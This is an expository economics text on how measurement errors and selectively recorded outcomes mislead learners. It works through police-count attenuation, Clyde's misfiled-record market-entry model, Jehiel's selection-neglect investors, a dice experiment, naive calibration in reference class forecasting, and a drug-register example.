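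### Errors in American police counts

American police records can contain large errors. According to FBI figures, New York City had 37,240 sworn officers in 2002, 28,614 in 2003 and 35,513 in 2004. If these figures were right, the city would have lost nearly a quarter of its officers and replaced most of them within a year. The 2003 figure in the police department's internal documents is 36,700. Whoever reported the lower number to the FBI may have counted only the largest bureaus, or left out the officers who police the subway and public housing.

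This example comes from *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2018), a study of 242 cities from 1960 to 2010. It compares the FBI's police counts, which police departments supply, with counts that the Census Bureau collects from other city officials. In *Are Big Cities More Dangerous?* (2019), a memo he circulated with the full article, McCrary calls the amount of error he and Chalfin found "shockingly high".

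The two counts agree closely on how many officers a city has. The slope was 0.99 when Chalfin and McCrary plotted the logarithm of one count against that of the other, but only 0.22 when they compared growth from one year to the next. A modest error hardly affects comparisons between cities, because their police forces differ greatly in size. But a city's own force changes little in a year, so the same error can be larger than the real change.

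Some of the disagreement arises because the two agencies ask about different dates. In monthly data from Chicago, more than a quarter of the variation in annual growth came from short-lived changes within the year. Officials may also disagree about whom to count. Some may include recruits still at the police academy, or report the number of officers the city has authorised instead of the number it employs.

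### Correcting the estimates with two counts

Most earlier studies used one count, usually the FBI's, and related its growth to the growth in crime a year later. Chalfin and McCrary used the Census count to work out how much errors in the FBI count had shrunk these estimates. If the errors are random, the slope of crime growth on FBI police growth is the true effect times the share of the FBI variation that is real. The slope of Census police growth on FBI police growth is that share, because the Census count contains the same real changes plus unrelated errors. Dividing the first slope by the second therefore gives the true effect.

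For murder, the uncorrected estimate from FBI counts is −0.204, which means that 10% more police are associated with about 2% fewer murders. The slope of growth in the Census police count on growth in the FBI count is 0.356, after allowing for population growth and anything that affects all the cities in a state in a given year. Dividing −0.204 by 0.356 gives a corrected estimate of about −0.57. With the counts swapped, the uncorrected estimate is −0.143 and the slope is 0.161, which gives a corrected estimate of about −0.89. The preferred estimate, −0.67, combines the two corrected estimates.

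The other crimes show the same pattern. Each figure is the percentage change in crime that goes with a 1% increase in police:

| Type of crime | Uncorrected, FBI counts | Uncorrected, Census counts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.67 |
| Robbery | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.56 |
| Motor vehicle theft | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.34 |
| Burglary | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| All violent crime | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.34 |
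| All property crime | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| All crime, weighted by cost | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.47 |

Chalfin and McCrary say that earlier estimates of this kind were too small by a factor of four to five. In the table, the corrected figures are about three times the FBI-based ones and mostly five to seven times the Census-based ones.

Removing the obvious errors isn't enough to correct the attenuation. Dropping about 1,000 of the 10,589 records, those with no growth or with changes of more than 20%, moved the FBI-based estimate for murder only from −0.20 to −0.36. Adding more control variables can even make attenuation worse, because the controls explain some of the real changes in police numbers but none of the errors.

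The correction works only if the errors in the two counts are unrelated to each other, to the real changes and to everything else that affects crime. Chalfin and McCrary tested whether the estimates from the two directions agreed and found that the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But this test can't detect errors that the two counts share. If both officials copied the same wrong number, for example, both corrected estimates would be too small by the same factor and would still agree.

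Correcting the raw estimate could change a hiring decision. Chalfin and McCrary put police spending at $341 per resident and the cost of crime at $995. By their reckoning, hiring pays for itself if a 1% increase in police reduces the total cost of crime by more than 341 ÷ 995, or about 0.34%. The raw FBI-based estimate of that reduction is 0.14%, which suggests that cities have too many officers, while the corrected estimate of 0.47% suggests that they have too few. The corrected estimate is imprecise, however, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14% to 0.81%.

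### Noise or reverse causation?

Before this study, most economists attributed the small estimates to simultaneity bias. If cities hire officers when they expect crime to rise, police numbers and crime will tend to rise together, and police will look less effective than they are. *The Effect of Police on Crime* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2013), an early version of the study, argues that the main obstacle was "not necessarily simultaneity bias" but error in the police counts.

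The two-count method doesn't remove simultaneity bias. Chalfin and McCrary argue that any remaining bias would make police look less effective than they are. Adding controls for the local economy, the make-up of the population and city trends hardly changed their results. With all of these controls, the cost-weighted estimate for 1970 to 2002 went from −0.43 to −0.41.

Other studies use only changes in police numbers that have an outside cause. This approach deals with both simultaneity and random errors in the counts. Evans and Owens used federal hiring grants between 1990 and 2001 and estimated effects of −0.99 on violent crime and −0.26 on property crime. For the same years, the two-count method gives −0.83 and −0.31. This agreement suggests that simultaneity adds little bias once the errors are corrected, but the grant-based estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

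Crudu and Moharir also reproduced the corrected estimates in *Narrow and Wide Replication of Chalfin and McCrary (REStat, 2018)*, and then added data up to 2019. With the added data, the effect on murder shrank from −0.67 to −0.56 and the cost-weighted effect from −0.47 to −0.44, while the effect on violent crime stayed at about −0.35. They were less sure that police reduce violent crime more than property crime. On the original data, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 7.5% in the original article and 4.6% in the replication, and they warn that this comparison is especially sensitive to how one calculates the standard errors.

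### Attenuation without the trap

These studies document attenuation, but they don't show that any city is in Clyde's trap. Leaders in the trap never change police numbers on purpose, and accidental changes are tiny. In the American data, however, the agreement between the two counts implies that the yearly change in real police numbers has a standard deviation of roughly 3.5%. Without such changes, the two-count method couldn't work, because changes in the two counts would match only by chance.

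The cities don't fit the better steady state either, at least in the model's simplest form. If the cost of crime is the only thing that moves police numbers, the strong response requires at least half of the variation in the records to be real. For the FBI counts, only about 36% is. In the simple model, a share that low could persist only at the weak response, and even the slightest disturbance would move cities away from it. Either much of the real variation has other causes, such as budgets and grants, or city leaders don't learn from these records the way the model assumes.

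The naive readers Chalfin and McCrary identified were researchers, whose small and sometimes positive estimates had led to a debate about whether police reduce crime at all. Chalfin and McCrary didn't study what city leaders believe or how they use crime research. The two police counts can't show whether those estimates ever persuaded a city to hire fewer officers and so made later records noisier.

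## Market entry: when misfiled records make bad markets look good

Clyde's second application is about firms deciding whether to enter a market. Each firm knows exactly what its own market is like, but it learns about profits from records of earlier entrants, which describe their markets only roughly. For example, a statistics office may blur locations to protect privacy or use categories that are too broad. These errors in the records of where people acted make losing ventures look worth trying, whereas in the police model, errors in the records of what leaders did make a useful policy look useless.

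Suppose the markets are sites for coffee shops, evenly spaced along a road from the edge of town (0) to the centre (1). A shop at location z has an expected profit of (z − 1/2) × €100,000 a year. A shop at 0.7 can expect to make €20,000 a year, and a shop at 0.45 can expect to lose €5,000. Staying out earns nothing, so an owner who knew this formula would open at any site beyond 0.5.

Clyde's owners don't know it, so they consult a public register of past shops. The register gives each shop's profit correctly but lists the shop at a random point within a distance h of its true location. (The rule changes slightly near the ends of the road so that no shop is listed off it.) An owner with a site at 0.45 averages the profits of the shops listed at 0.45 and opens if the average is above zero.

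### Why poor sites look profitable

Let h be 0.1, and suppose that owners have so far opened shops only where they should, above 0.5. A woman considers opening one at 0.42, where she would lose €8,000 a year on average. Nobody has ever opened there, but the register lists a few shops at 0.42. Those shops are actually between 0.50 and 0.52, because no shop is more than 0.1 from its listed position and there are none below 0.5. They make €1,000 on average, so she opens her shop.

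She makes this mistake only because locations are blurred and poor sites have no shops. With exact locations, she would find no shops at 0.42 and nothing to encourage her. If owners had opened along the whole road, the shops listed at 0.42 would come from anywhere between 0.32 and 0.52 and would average the correct loss of €8,000.

Once owners open on poor sites, their losses appear in the register and make those sites look worse. In the resulting steady state, or proxy equilibrium, there is a cut-off, c. Owners open beyond c and stay out below it. The shops listed at c are then really between c and c + h, so their average location is c + h/2 and their average profit is c + h/2 − 1/2. An owner exactly at the cut-off must expect to break even, which gives

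c = 1/2 − h/2

With h = 0.1, owners open from 0.45. The shops between 0.45 and 0.5 occupy 0.05 of the 0.55 of the road that has shops, so about 9% of entrants can expect a loss. The formula holds as long as h is below one third, and the other columns below follow from it:

| Error in location (h) | Owners open from | Entrants who should expect a loss | Possible profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 1% | 0.01% |
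| 0.05 | 0.475 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 17% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 23% | 9% |

The distortion shrinks smoothly as the records improve. Halving the error halves the stretch of road where owners make the wrong choice and cuts the lost profit to a quarter. The police trap, by contrast, exists however small the errors are. The difference arises because a misfiled coffee shop is never more than h from its listed location, so its profit is close to what a shop there would earn.

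Owners may not settle at the cut-off straight away. If each generation learned only from the shops of the generation before, a generation that opened from 0.5 would be followed by one that opened from 0.4. The next would see those losses and go back to 0.5, and so on for ever. If owners instead pooled the records of the last two generations, the swings would die out and the cut-off would settle at 0.45. (These dynamics are not part of Clyde's analysis, but they follow from his equations.)

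### Why more noise means more entry

Clyde proves that in the equilibrium with entry, a larger h always lowers the cut-off. The shops listed at the cut-off come only from better sites, because nobody opens on worse ones. A larger h makes the register blurrier, so shops from further up the road, which are more profitable still, are also listed there. This raises the average profit of shops listed at the cut-off above zero, so owners slightly below the old cut-off now want to open too.

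If the data are fixed, a blurrier register can instead improve owners' choices. In Clyde's example, the records come from a time when shops opened along the whole road, and expected profit has two sudden jumps. It is z − 5/2 in the first quarter of the road, z − 1/2 in the second and z + 1/2 in the half nearest the centre. Owners should still open only beyond 0.5. They open from 0.444 when h = 0.3, but from 0.474 when h = 0.4. The wider range takes in more good sites and more terrible ones, and the terrible ones lower the average more than the good ones raise it. In the equilibrium, no shops open at the terrible sites, so the register contains no losses from them.

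### An equilibrium with no entry

Clyde's 2023 draft also states that there is always a second equilibrium, in which nobody enters any market. The only data then come from firms that enter by accident. Clyde supposes that these accidents are far more common in bad markets than in good ones, so most of the records show bad results, which discourages everyone from entering.

This doesn't work for the coffee shops. With h = 0.1, every shop listed at 0.8 is really between 0.7 and 0.9, where all sites are profitable. Accidental openings there may be rare, but they will make money on average, so an owner with a site at 0.8 will want to open. For bad results to discourage everyone, even the shops listed at the very centre must include some from loss-making sites. This requires the break-even point to be less than h from the end of the road, as it would be if owners needed a site beyond 0.93 to make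 a profit.

The trembles in Clyde's definition ensure that there are some records. Without any, a pessimistic belief could persist, like the commuter's belief about the river road.

### Jehiel's investors

Records can also encourage bad ventures even when every entry is correct. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, studies investors who see only the projects that earlier investors carried out. An investor forms an impression of his own project and looks at past projects that give him the same impression. If their average return exceeds the cost, he invests.

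An investor's impression of a project may differ from that of the person who originally chose it, for instance because one looked at the product and the other at the management. In Jehiel's main example, half of all possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. An investor is equally likely to see a lucrative business as Good or Medium, and a poor one as Bad or Medium. Given a business's quality, different investors' impressions of it are independent.

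Suppose a lucrative business returns 100, a poor one returns nothing, and either costs 80 to open. A business that looks Medium is equally likely to be lucrative or poor, so it returns 50 on average. Investors should therefore open only businesses that look Good.

If earlier investors opened only lucrative businesses, the records contain no others. Half of these businesses look Medium to the next investor, who concludes that Medium businesses return 100. The Medium businesses he opens lose him 30 on average. When everyone reasons this way, poor businesses enter the records too, until the recorded businesses that look Medium return 80 on average and investors are indifferent about opening more. This happens when investors open a third of their Medium businesses.

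The bias would disappear if all investors had the same impression of a business. An investor would then compare his Medium business only with others that had looked Medium to the people who opened them, and these return 50. Exact locations would protect the coffee shop owners for the same reason. Missing cases do no harm here as long as the learner sorts past cases by the same feature that earlier people used to choose them.

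Jehiel proves that investors overrate their projects and invest too much whenever higher signals are stronger evidence of higher returns. Without this condition, they can invest too little. In *Naive Calibration*, Antler and Bachi (2024) describe a related process that leads to seemingly pessimistic behaviour.

### When better signals and better investors make things worse

Suppose investors become better at judging businesses, so that a lucrative one looks Good, and a poor one Bad, more than half the time. Let this probability be g, with all other businesses looking Medium. Investors who chose correctly would gain 10g for each business they considered. But the investors in Jehiel's example gain nothing on average until g reaches 3/4, so the gain they miss rises from 2.5 to 7.5 as g rises from 1/4 to 3/4.

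The reason is that lucrative and poor businesses are equally likely to look Medium. The average return an investor finds for Medium businesses is therefore the average return of all the businesses people have opened. As long as it is above 80, investors open more Medium businesses, so they stop only when businesses as a group just cover their costs. Above 3/4, they already open every Medium business, and further improvements raise their profits. (These figures extend Jehiel's example.)

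Jehiel finds a similar pattern when the impression equals the return plus bell-curve noise. Compared with the best strategy, investors lose little if the noise is very small or very large, and lose most at some level in between. Clyde explains why his own model differs. In Jehiel's model, a better signal helps an investor tell good projects from bad ones, but it also makes earlier investors more selective, so the recorded projects look better than projects in general. Making the coffee shop register more accurate doesn't make owners with a given cut-off more selective, so only the helpful effect remains.

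Rational investors can also harm naive ones. If half the investors in the example are rational and open only Good businesses, the records contain fewer failures, and naive investors open two thirds of their Medium businesses instead of one third. If two thirds are rational, naive investors open all their Medium businesses. A naive investor then loses 10 on average for each business he considers, whereas he would break even if everyone were naive. Jehiel proves more generally that naive investors invest more, or at least no less, as the share of rational investors grows.

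### An experiment with dice

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, tested these predictions with 192 people in a Berlin laboratory. Each project was a roll of three ten-sided dice and succeeded if the total was at least 22. Participants saw one die and decided whether to invest. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40.

A project needed a success rate of about 29% to be worth the cost. The true rate is 28% when the visible die shows 8 and 36% when it shows 9, so a risk-neutral player should invest only on a 9 or a 10. Participants played in groups of three and, in the main treatment, saw the results of projects the other two had invested in. The others had chosen by looking at different dice. If they invested on 6 or more, their projects would succeed 30% of the time when the participant's own die showed 6, twice the true rate of 15%. A fully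 naive player would therefore invest on a 6 as well.

There were four treatments, with 48 people in each. The last three columns show the share of die values on which a player invests, and the observed figures come from the last five of 20 rounds:

| Results that participants saw | Best strategy | Naive prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects, including rejected ones | 20% | 20% | 28% |
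| Chosen projects, with everyone looking at the same die | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| Chosen projects, with each person looking at a different die | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| The same, but a robot that invested only in successes replaced one player | 20% | 58% | 42% |

Investment rose across the treatments in the predicted order. Hiding the rejected projects raised it by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3, and adding the robot raised it by another 6. If participants had been fully naive, hiding the rejected projects would have raised investment by 30 points, so the actual effect was only about a quarter as large. Participants also invested too much when they saw every project, which selection can't explain. Barron and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy investing for its own sake, since fewer than 15% of participants sought risk in a separate task.

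Participants knew exactly how the dice determined success, so they could have ignored the records and worked out the best strategy. When Barron and colleagues withheld this information in extra sessions, people invested even more. Investors outside the laboratory rarely know exactly what determines success either, so the bias could be stronger there.

A second experiment, with 1,000 people online, separated beliefs from tastes. Each person made one set of investment decisions using records from earlier participants, then made choices in two sets of lotteries with stated odds. One set used the true chances of success, and the other used the chances a fully naive reader would infer from the records. On a scale where 1 means investing as in the lotteries with true odds and 0 means investing as in the naive ones, the average in the main version was −0.09. A taste for risk or for investing can't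 easily explain this result, because each person's investments were compared with their own lottery choices. When success required a total of only 17, the average was 0.26. People were less naive with two dice instead of three, but still substantially so.

Both experiments recorded every die correctly, so they show that people neglect missing cases but don't test whether people neglect misfiled ones. Clyde's owners go wrong because they trust the listed locations. An experimenter could test for this mistake by showing participants all their own information exactly but filing each past project under a number one or two away from the true one. People might distrust a register they know is imprecise more readily than they notice which projects are missing.

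### What business failures can tell us

Clyde cites a calculation from US Census Bureau data that half of new firms leave the market within five years. He also cites British figures showing that 38% of businesses started in 2016 survived five years. These high failure rates are consistent with his model and with Jehiel's, but they are weak evidence for either.

A business can be a good bet even if it will probably fail. In the dice game, someone who invests only on a 9 or a 10 loses the stake about 60% of the time, but still profits on average because successes pay so well. A naive player who invests on anything from 6 up loses it 71% of the time. An observer who saw only one of these failure rates, and didn't know how much the successes earned, couldn't tell which player produced it. Some closures aren't failures, since owners also retire or sell.

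Evidence about who becomes an entrepreneur bears more directly on the mechanism. Lerner and Malmendier found in 2013 that business students were less likely to start companies after graduating if more of their classmates had been entrepreneurs before the course. Jehiel suggests that this fits his model if the classmates' early ventures were close to random, because the students would then have seen a less selective sample with more failures. But the classmates may have talked the students out of bad ideas, which would produce the same pattern even if the students did not neglect selection.

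## Project selection: when correcting for past errors makes judgement worse

Jehiel's investors and the coffee shop owners trust their records and open too many businesses. An agent who corrects for past overestimates can make the opposite mistake and turn down good projects. Antler and Bachi study this mistake in the 2026 version of *Naive Calibration*. Their decision maker works out how much past estimates exceeded results on average, then subtracts that amount from each new estimate. But she knows the results only of projects that went ahead, and most of these had high estimates.

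Governments make a similar correction, called reference class forecasting. To estimate the cost of a new tunnel, a planner looks up how the costs of past tunnels compared with their estimates. If they cost 20% more on average, she adds 20% to the new estimate. The UK government's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, which covers transport projects, calls this an "outside view" and recommends it because people tend to underestimate costs. The government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* provides standard percentages, or uplifts, for appraisers who lack better data, though it also tells them to allow for what is unusual about their project.

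The transport uplifts come from comparing final figures with the estimates made when business cases were approved, according to the UK government's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*. Projects that never went ahead have no final figures, so they can't affect the percentages.

### How the correction feeds on itself

In Antler and Bachi's main example, an entrepreneur considers many projects. Each costs c and returns θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her estimate of the return, s, equals θ with probability p. Otherwise, it is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the project. Estimates and returns both average 0.5, so the estimates are unbiased overall.

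High estimates still tend to be too high. Among projects with the estimate s, a share p return exactly s, and the rest return 0.5 on average. So:

average return = ps + (1 − p)/2

average overestimate = (1 − p)(s − 1/2)

If she carries out every project with an estimate above some cut-off t, the estimates in her records average (1 + t)/2. By the second formula, the average overestimate in her records is (1 − p)t/2. She takes this number, b, for a constant bias and subtracts it from every new estimate. She then carries out a project if s − b is at least c, so her cut-off is c + b. In a steady state, this cut-off has to produce the same b:

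b = (1 − p)(c + b)/2

b = c(1 − p)/(1 + p)

Suppose c is 0.4 and p is 0.8. She first trusts her estimates, so her cut-off is 0.4 and her records show an average overestimate of 0.040. She then raises her cut-off to 0.440. This removes the projects with the lowest estimates, which had the smallest overestimates, so her new records show an average of 0.044. When she raises her cut-off to 0.444, the average becomes 0.0444, and further rounds hardly change it.

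She should have lowered her cut-off instead. A project with an estimate of 0.4 returns 0.42 on average, because the random estimates include many low ones for quite good projects. An entrepreneur who knew how estimates relate to returns and used Bayes' rule would accept any project with an estimate above 0.375. Her cut-off was 0.025 too high before the correction and is now 0.069 too high.

An auditor who compared her forecasts with her results would miss the mistake. The projects she carries out have corrected estimates that average 0.678, and they return 0.678 on average, so the auditor would find no bias.

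The damage depends on how noisy the estimates are. The profit figures below aren't in the article but follow from its example, with a cost of 0.4:

| Chance that an estimate is right (p) | Best cut-off | Cut-off after correction | Profit lost by trusting estimates | Profit lost after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.444 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.533 | 2% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.667 | 16% | 44% |

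The correction can also help. If projects cost 0.8 instead of 0.4, only exceptional ones are worth carrying out, and estimates near the cut-off really are inflated. The best cut-off is then 0.875, and the correction leads to 0.889. The entrepreneur loses about 1% of the possible profit, compared with 36% if she trusted her estimates. Antler and Bachi make the same point with an example in which returns and errors follow bell curves. In both examples the correction goes too far, but making no correction would be worse.

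### Selected records and too simple a rule

The entrepreneur's mistake has two causes, and removing either one changes the result. First, if her records included every project she considered, the average overestimate would be zero and she would go back to a cut-off of 0.4, which is still slightly too high but much closer to 0.375.

Even some of the missing results would help. If she learned how half of her rejected projects turned out, perhaps because competitors took them on, her perceived bias would fall from 0.044 to 0.015. If she learned how a tenth turned out, it would fall to 0.036.

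Now suppose her records are still incomplete, but instead of subtracting a constant, she fits a straight line that predicts returns from estimates. In this example the true relation is a straight line, and leaving out the low estimates doesn't tilt it. She finds that the average return is 0.1 + 0.8s and sets her cut-off at 0.375, which is exactly right.

A fitted line is less reliable when the true relation is curved. If average returns rise more and more steeply as estimates rise, a line fitted to the accepted projects predicts returns that are too low at the cut-off, so she still rejects too many projects. If the curve flattens instead, the line predicts returns that are too high there, and she accepts too many.

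Planners who use reference class forecasting usually adjust by a percentage. Antler and Bachi show that percentage adjustments also make predictions too low on average, under a slightly different assumption about the errors. In the example, the entrepreneur would end up cutting every estimate by about 6%, which gives her a cut-off of 0.425.

### How far the result extends

The general model covers any decision in which a higher estimate leads the agent to do more, such as investing more or bidding higher, and in which doing more never makes her less likely to learn the true value. It also assumes that higher estimates go with higher true values, and that the average overestimate doesn't fall as estimates rise. This last condition holds, for example, when true values follow a bell curve and the estimate adds independent bell-curve noise to the true value.

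Under these assumptions, the bias perceived by an agent with some records is never smaller than the true average bias of all the estimates. If estimates and true values stay within fixed limits, her perceived bias settles at a steady state with probability 1 as records build up. But if she becomes so pessimistic that she rejects every project, she collects no new evidence and can keep a false belief indefinitely.

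Antler and Bachi also work out which ways of keeping records make the perceived bias larger. Suppose one firm's chance of recording a result is proportional to the money it invested, and another's is proportional to the square of that amount. The second firm's records contain a larger share of large investments, and so of high estimates, which makes its perceived bias larger. In general, recording rule A produces at least as large a bias as rule B if A's chance of recording, divided by B's, never falls as the agent does more. If that ratio does fall somewhere and both rules are continuous, B produces the larger bias in at least one situation.

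This result also applies to second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to her. Suppose the bidders' values are unrelated to each other, and each bidder has only an estimate of her own value and learns the truth only if she wins. With more competitors, she needs a higher estimate to win, so her records contain larger overestimates. If values and estimates lie between 1 and 2 and each estimate is right with probability 0.8, as in the entrepreneur's example, the perceived bias is 0.033 with two bidders, 0.067 with five and 0.082 with ten.

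The correction doesn't spiral here, because all the bidders lower their bids by the same amount and the one with the highest estimate still wins. But the seller earns less. With two bidders, the average price is 1.30, compared with 1.37 if both used Bayes' rule.

Learning from better decision makers reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose nearly all the records come from Bayesian entrepreneurs, who use the cut-off of 0.375. The average overestimate in their records is 0.0375, so a naive entrepreneur who relies on them sets her cut-off at 0.4375 instead of 0.444. The Bayesians choose correctly, but they also reject projects with low estimates, so their records are still a selected sample.

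### Why similar records can cause optimism

Jehiel's investors also learn only from projects that went ahead, yet they invest too much. Antler and Bachi attribute the difference to the available records. Their entrepreneur has the original estimates that led people to choose the projects, while Jehiel's investor has only the returns. He therefore forms fresh impressions of the old projects and looks for those that resemble his own project.

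Suppose Bayesian entrepreneurs chose all the past projects, and a naive entrepreneur now has a project with an estimate of 0.37. Projects with that estimate return 0.396 on average, slightly less than the cost of 0.4. She subtracts the past projects' average overestimate of 0.0375 and expects about 0.33, so she turns the project down.

Jehiel's investor instead finds past projects that look like 0.37 to him. About 44% of them really do return 0.37, and went ahead only because the original estimate was wrong. His own impression is wrong for the other 56%, which return 0.65 on average, like the records as a whole. He therefore expects about 0.53 and invests. (These figures apply Jehiel's method to Antler and Bachi's example.)

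The two agents would draw opposite conclusions from the same past projects. One treats the average error on successful applications as if it applied to a borderline case. The other compares a borderline case with projects that once looked better to somebody else.

In both models, the presence of rational agents leads naive ones to invest more. This harms Jehiel's investors, who already invest too much, but helps Antler and Bachi's entrepreneurs, who invest too little.

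### High hurdle rates

Many firms demand returns well above their cost of capital before they approve an investment. Antler and Bachi suggest that naive calibration may explain this pattern, which finance researchers call the hurdle rate premium puzzle. An entrepreneur who subtracts 0.044 from every estimate behaves just like one who trusts her estimates but demands an extra 0.044. But Antler and Bachi don't test the idea on company data, and the pattern has other good explanations.

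A firm short of money or managers may require a high return because it can take on only its best projects. A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment may want a high return before it gives up the chance to wait. Head offices may also require a higher return because they expect managers to exaggerate to win funding.

A premium can be justified. When projects cost 0.8, the entrepreneur should demand an estimate of 0.875, because estimates that high tend to be inflated. Shrinking estimates to correct the optimizer's curse follows the same reasoning. To support Antler and Bachi's explanation, researchers would have to show that firms demand too large a premium.

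Researchers could test this explanation by following firms after they begin to compare forecasts with results. If the firms calibrate naively, their hurdle rates should rise in line with the average shortfall on completed projects. If they are short of money or managers, the rates should rise when the shortage gets worse. Without such evidence, naive calibration is a possible cause of high hurdle rates, but there is little reason to think it is the main one.

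### When to adjust by past overruns

The case for reference class forecasting depends on why projects overrun. If promoters understate every cost by the same percentage, adding back that percentage is right for every project. If the estimates are unbiased and the overruns come only from selection, the same adjustment can be much too large for a borderline project.

When both causes are present, an imperfect correction can still be better than none. Suppose someone inflates all the entrepreneur's estimates by 0.2. With a cost of 0.4 and p = 0.8, she loses 8% of the possible profit if she trusts the estimates. If she calibrates naively, she subtracts the full 0.2 plus a further 0.044 and loses about 1%.

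Bent Flyvbjerg, who has promoted reference class forecasting, argues that honest mistakes would produce errors centred closer to zero, so persistent overruns point to misrepresentation. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that this doesn't follow, because the optimizer's curse can cause overruns even when forecasts are honest and unbiased.

To see how large this effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail projects proposed for Sweden's investment plan, treated their listed costs and benefits as the truth, and added random errors to produce estimates. They then selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. The selected projects cost roughly 15% more than estimated when errors were about 30%, and roughly 30% more when errors were about 50%. A survey of 21 studies found average overruns of between 0% and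 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of a realistic size. But the simulation can't show how much of the real overrun comes from selection, and Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deliberate deception also occurs.

Their analysis also shows when an uplift affects decisions. If an agency always picks the best 100 projects, adding the same percentage to every cost leaves the ranking unchanged, though it still improves the forecast of total spending. But if a project must show that its benefits exceed its costs, an uplift can lead the agency to reject it. Antler and Bachi's warning applies here, because the rejected project may have been worth building.

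Uplifts that differ between classes of project can improve the ranking if the agency knows the true bias of each class, but otherwise they may make the ranking worse. TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) describes a warning from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries that very large allowances distort comparisons between projects.

An average can also be a poor guide to any single project. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed 292 Swedish projects from their first appearance in a national plan, which reduces selection bias. Estimated costs rose by an average of 28% when projects moved from early to late planning, but by only about 7% between the decision to start building and completion. A minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the growth during planning. If one project in ten doubles in cost and the other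 nine stay on budget, the average overrun is 10%, but adding 10% to every budget would give nine projects too much and the tenth far too little.

An agency can forecast total costs accurately and still choose projects badly. The entrepreneur's corrected forecasts are right on average, yet she still rejects good projects. The UK government's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* puts the average rise in rail costs at only 7% once estimates include uplifts and contingencies, and Eliasson cites a 2021 study by Park which found that reference class forecasting had reduced overruns in the UK. But higher estimates reduce measured overruns almost automatically, so these results don't show that agencies are choosing well.

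A planner could judge borderline projects better by looking separately at past projects that only just won approval. If the entrepreneur did this at her cut-off of 0.444, she would find that such projects return about 0.456 on average. This is slightly more than their estimates and much more than their cost of 0.4, so she would have reason to lower her cut-off.

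## When nearly perfect measurement is good enough

Small errors in the register do the coffee shop owners little harm, but in the police model even tiny errors can sustain the belief that police have no effect on crime. Whether nearly perfect records lead to nearly correct beliefs depends largely on how often people take the action they want to learn about.

Suppose doctors treat an infection with either a new drug that cures 80% of patients or an old one that cures 20%. A national register correctly records who recovered, but 1% of its entries, at random, list the wrong drug. If half the patients get the new drug, its cure rate in the register is 79.4%, which is close enough to 80% for most purposes.

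Now suppose only 100 patients in 10,000 get the new drug. The register lists 99 of them correctly, and about 79 of those recovered. But it also lists 99 of the 9,900 patients who took the old drug as having taken the new one, and only about 20 of those recovered. So of the 198 patients listed as taking the new drug, about 99 recovered, a cure rate of 50%, although the register's error rate is still 1%.

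| Patients who get the new drug | Recorded cure rate of the new drug |
|---|---|
| 50% | 79% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 21% |

### How rare the errors have to be

Let q be the share of patients who get the new drug, e the chance that an entry lists the wrong drug, and p₁ and p₀ the true cure rates of the new and old drugs. A share q(1 − e) of all entries list the new drug correctly and a share (1 − q)e list it wrongly, so

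recorded cure rate = [q(1 − e)p₁ + (1 − q)e p₀] ÷ [q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e]

Subtracting this from p₁ gives the amount by which the register understates the new drug:

understatement = (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − q)e ÷ [q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e]

The understatement is the difference between the drugs times the share of wrong entries among those that list the new drug. When q and e are both small, that share is close to e ÷ (q + e). A 1% error rate therefore has little effect only if doctors give the new drug to far more than 1% of patients. At that error rate, they would have to give it to at least 10% of patients to keep the understatement within 5 percentage points. If they gave it to only 1%, the error rate would have to be below about 0.09%.

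Random errors like these shrink the difference between the drugs but don't reverse it. Even when only 0.1% of patients get the new drug, it looks 5 points better than the old one, so doctors who care only about cures will start to use it more. The mistake can last only if the new drug also has a disadvantage. If its side effects make it worth using only for a gain of at least 10 points, doctors who see a gain of 5 will drop it. If nearly everyone takes the new drug, the same misfiling makes the old one look almost as good.

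### Clyde's two theorems

Clyde's 2023 draft contains two general theorems about nearly perfect proxies. One applies when behaviour has full support, meaning that people take every action with positive probability in every situation. Naive beliefs then fall within any chosen margin of the truth if the proxy is accurate enough. Clyde measures accuracy by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and recorded probabilities of any event. In the drug example, this distance is at most 1%.

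The accuracy required depends on how often doctors use the new drug. If 1% of patients get it, reducing the error rate to 0.01% brings the recorded cure rate back to 79.4%. But for any error rate above zero, doctors could use the drug so rarely that the errors would distort the recorded cure rate again.

Full support must also hold within each situation. Suppose half of younger patients get the new drug but no older patients do. If the register gives ages correctly, every older patient it lists under the new drug really took the old one. Doctors will conclude that the new drug works no better than the old one for older patients, even though many younger patients take it.

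The other theorem covers behaviour without full support. Clyde assumes there are finitely many circumstances, actions and outcomes, and that any outcome can follow any action. He works out exactly which strategies can persist as proxy equilibria when errors are arbitrarily rare. A strategy has to meet two conditions, one for the actions people take and one for those they don't.

With nearly perfect records, people have nearly correct beliefs about the actions they take, so each of those actions must actually be the best of the ones in use. The draft states this condition too loosely, requiring only that each action be best in some circumstances. That would allow city leaders to hire police only where crime does no harm. Clyde's examples rely on the stricter condition that each action be best in the circumstances where people take it.

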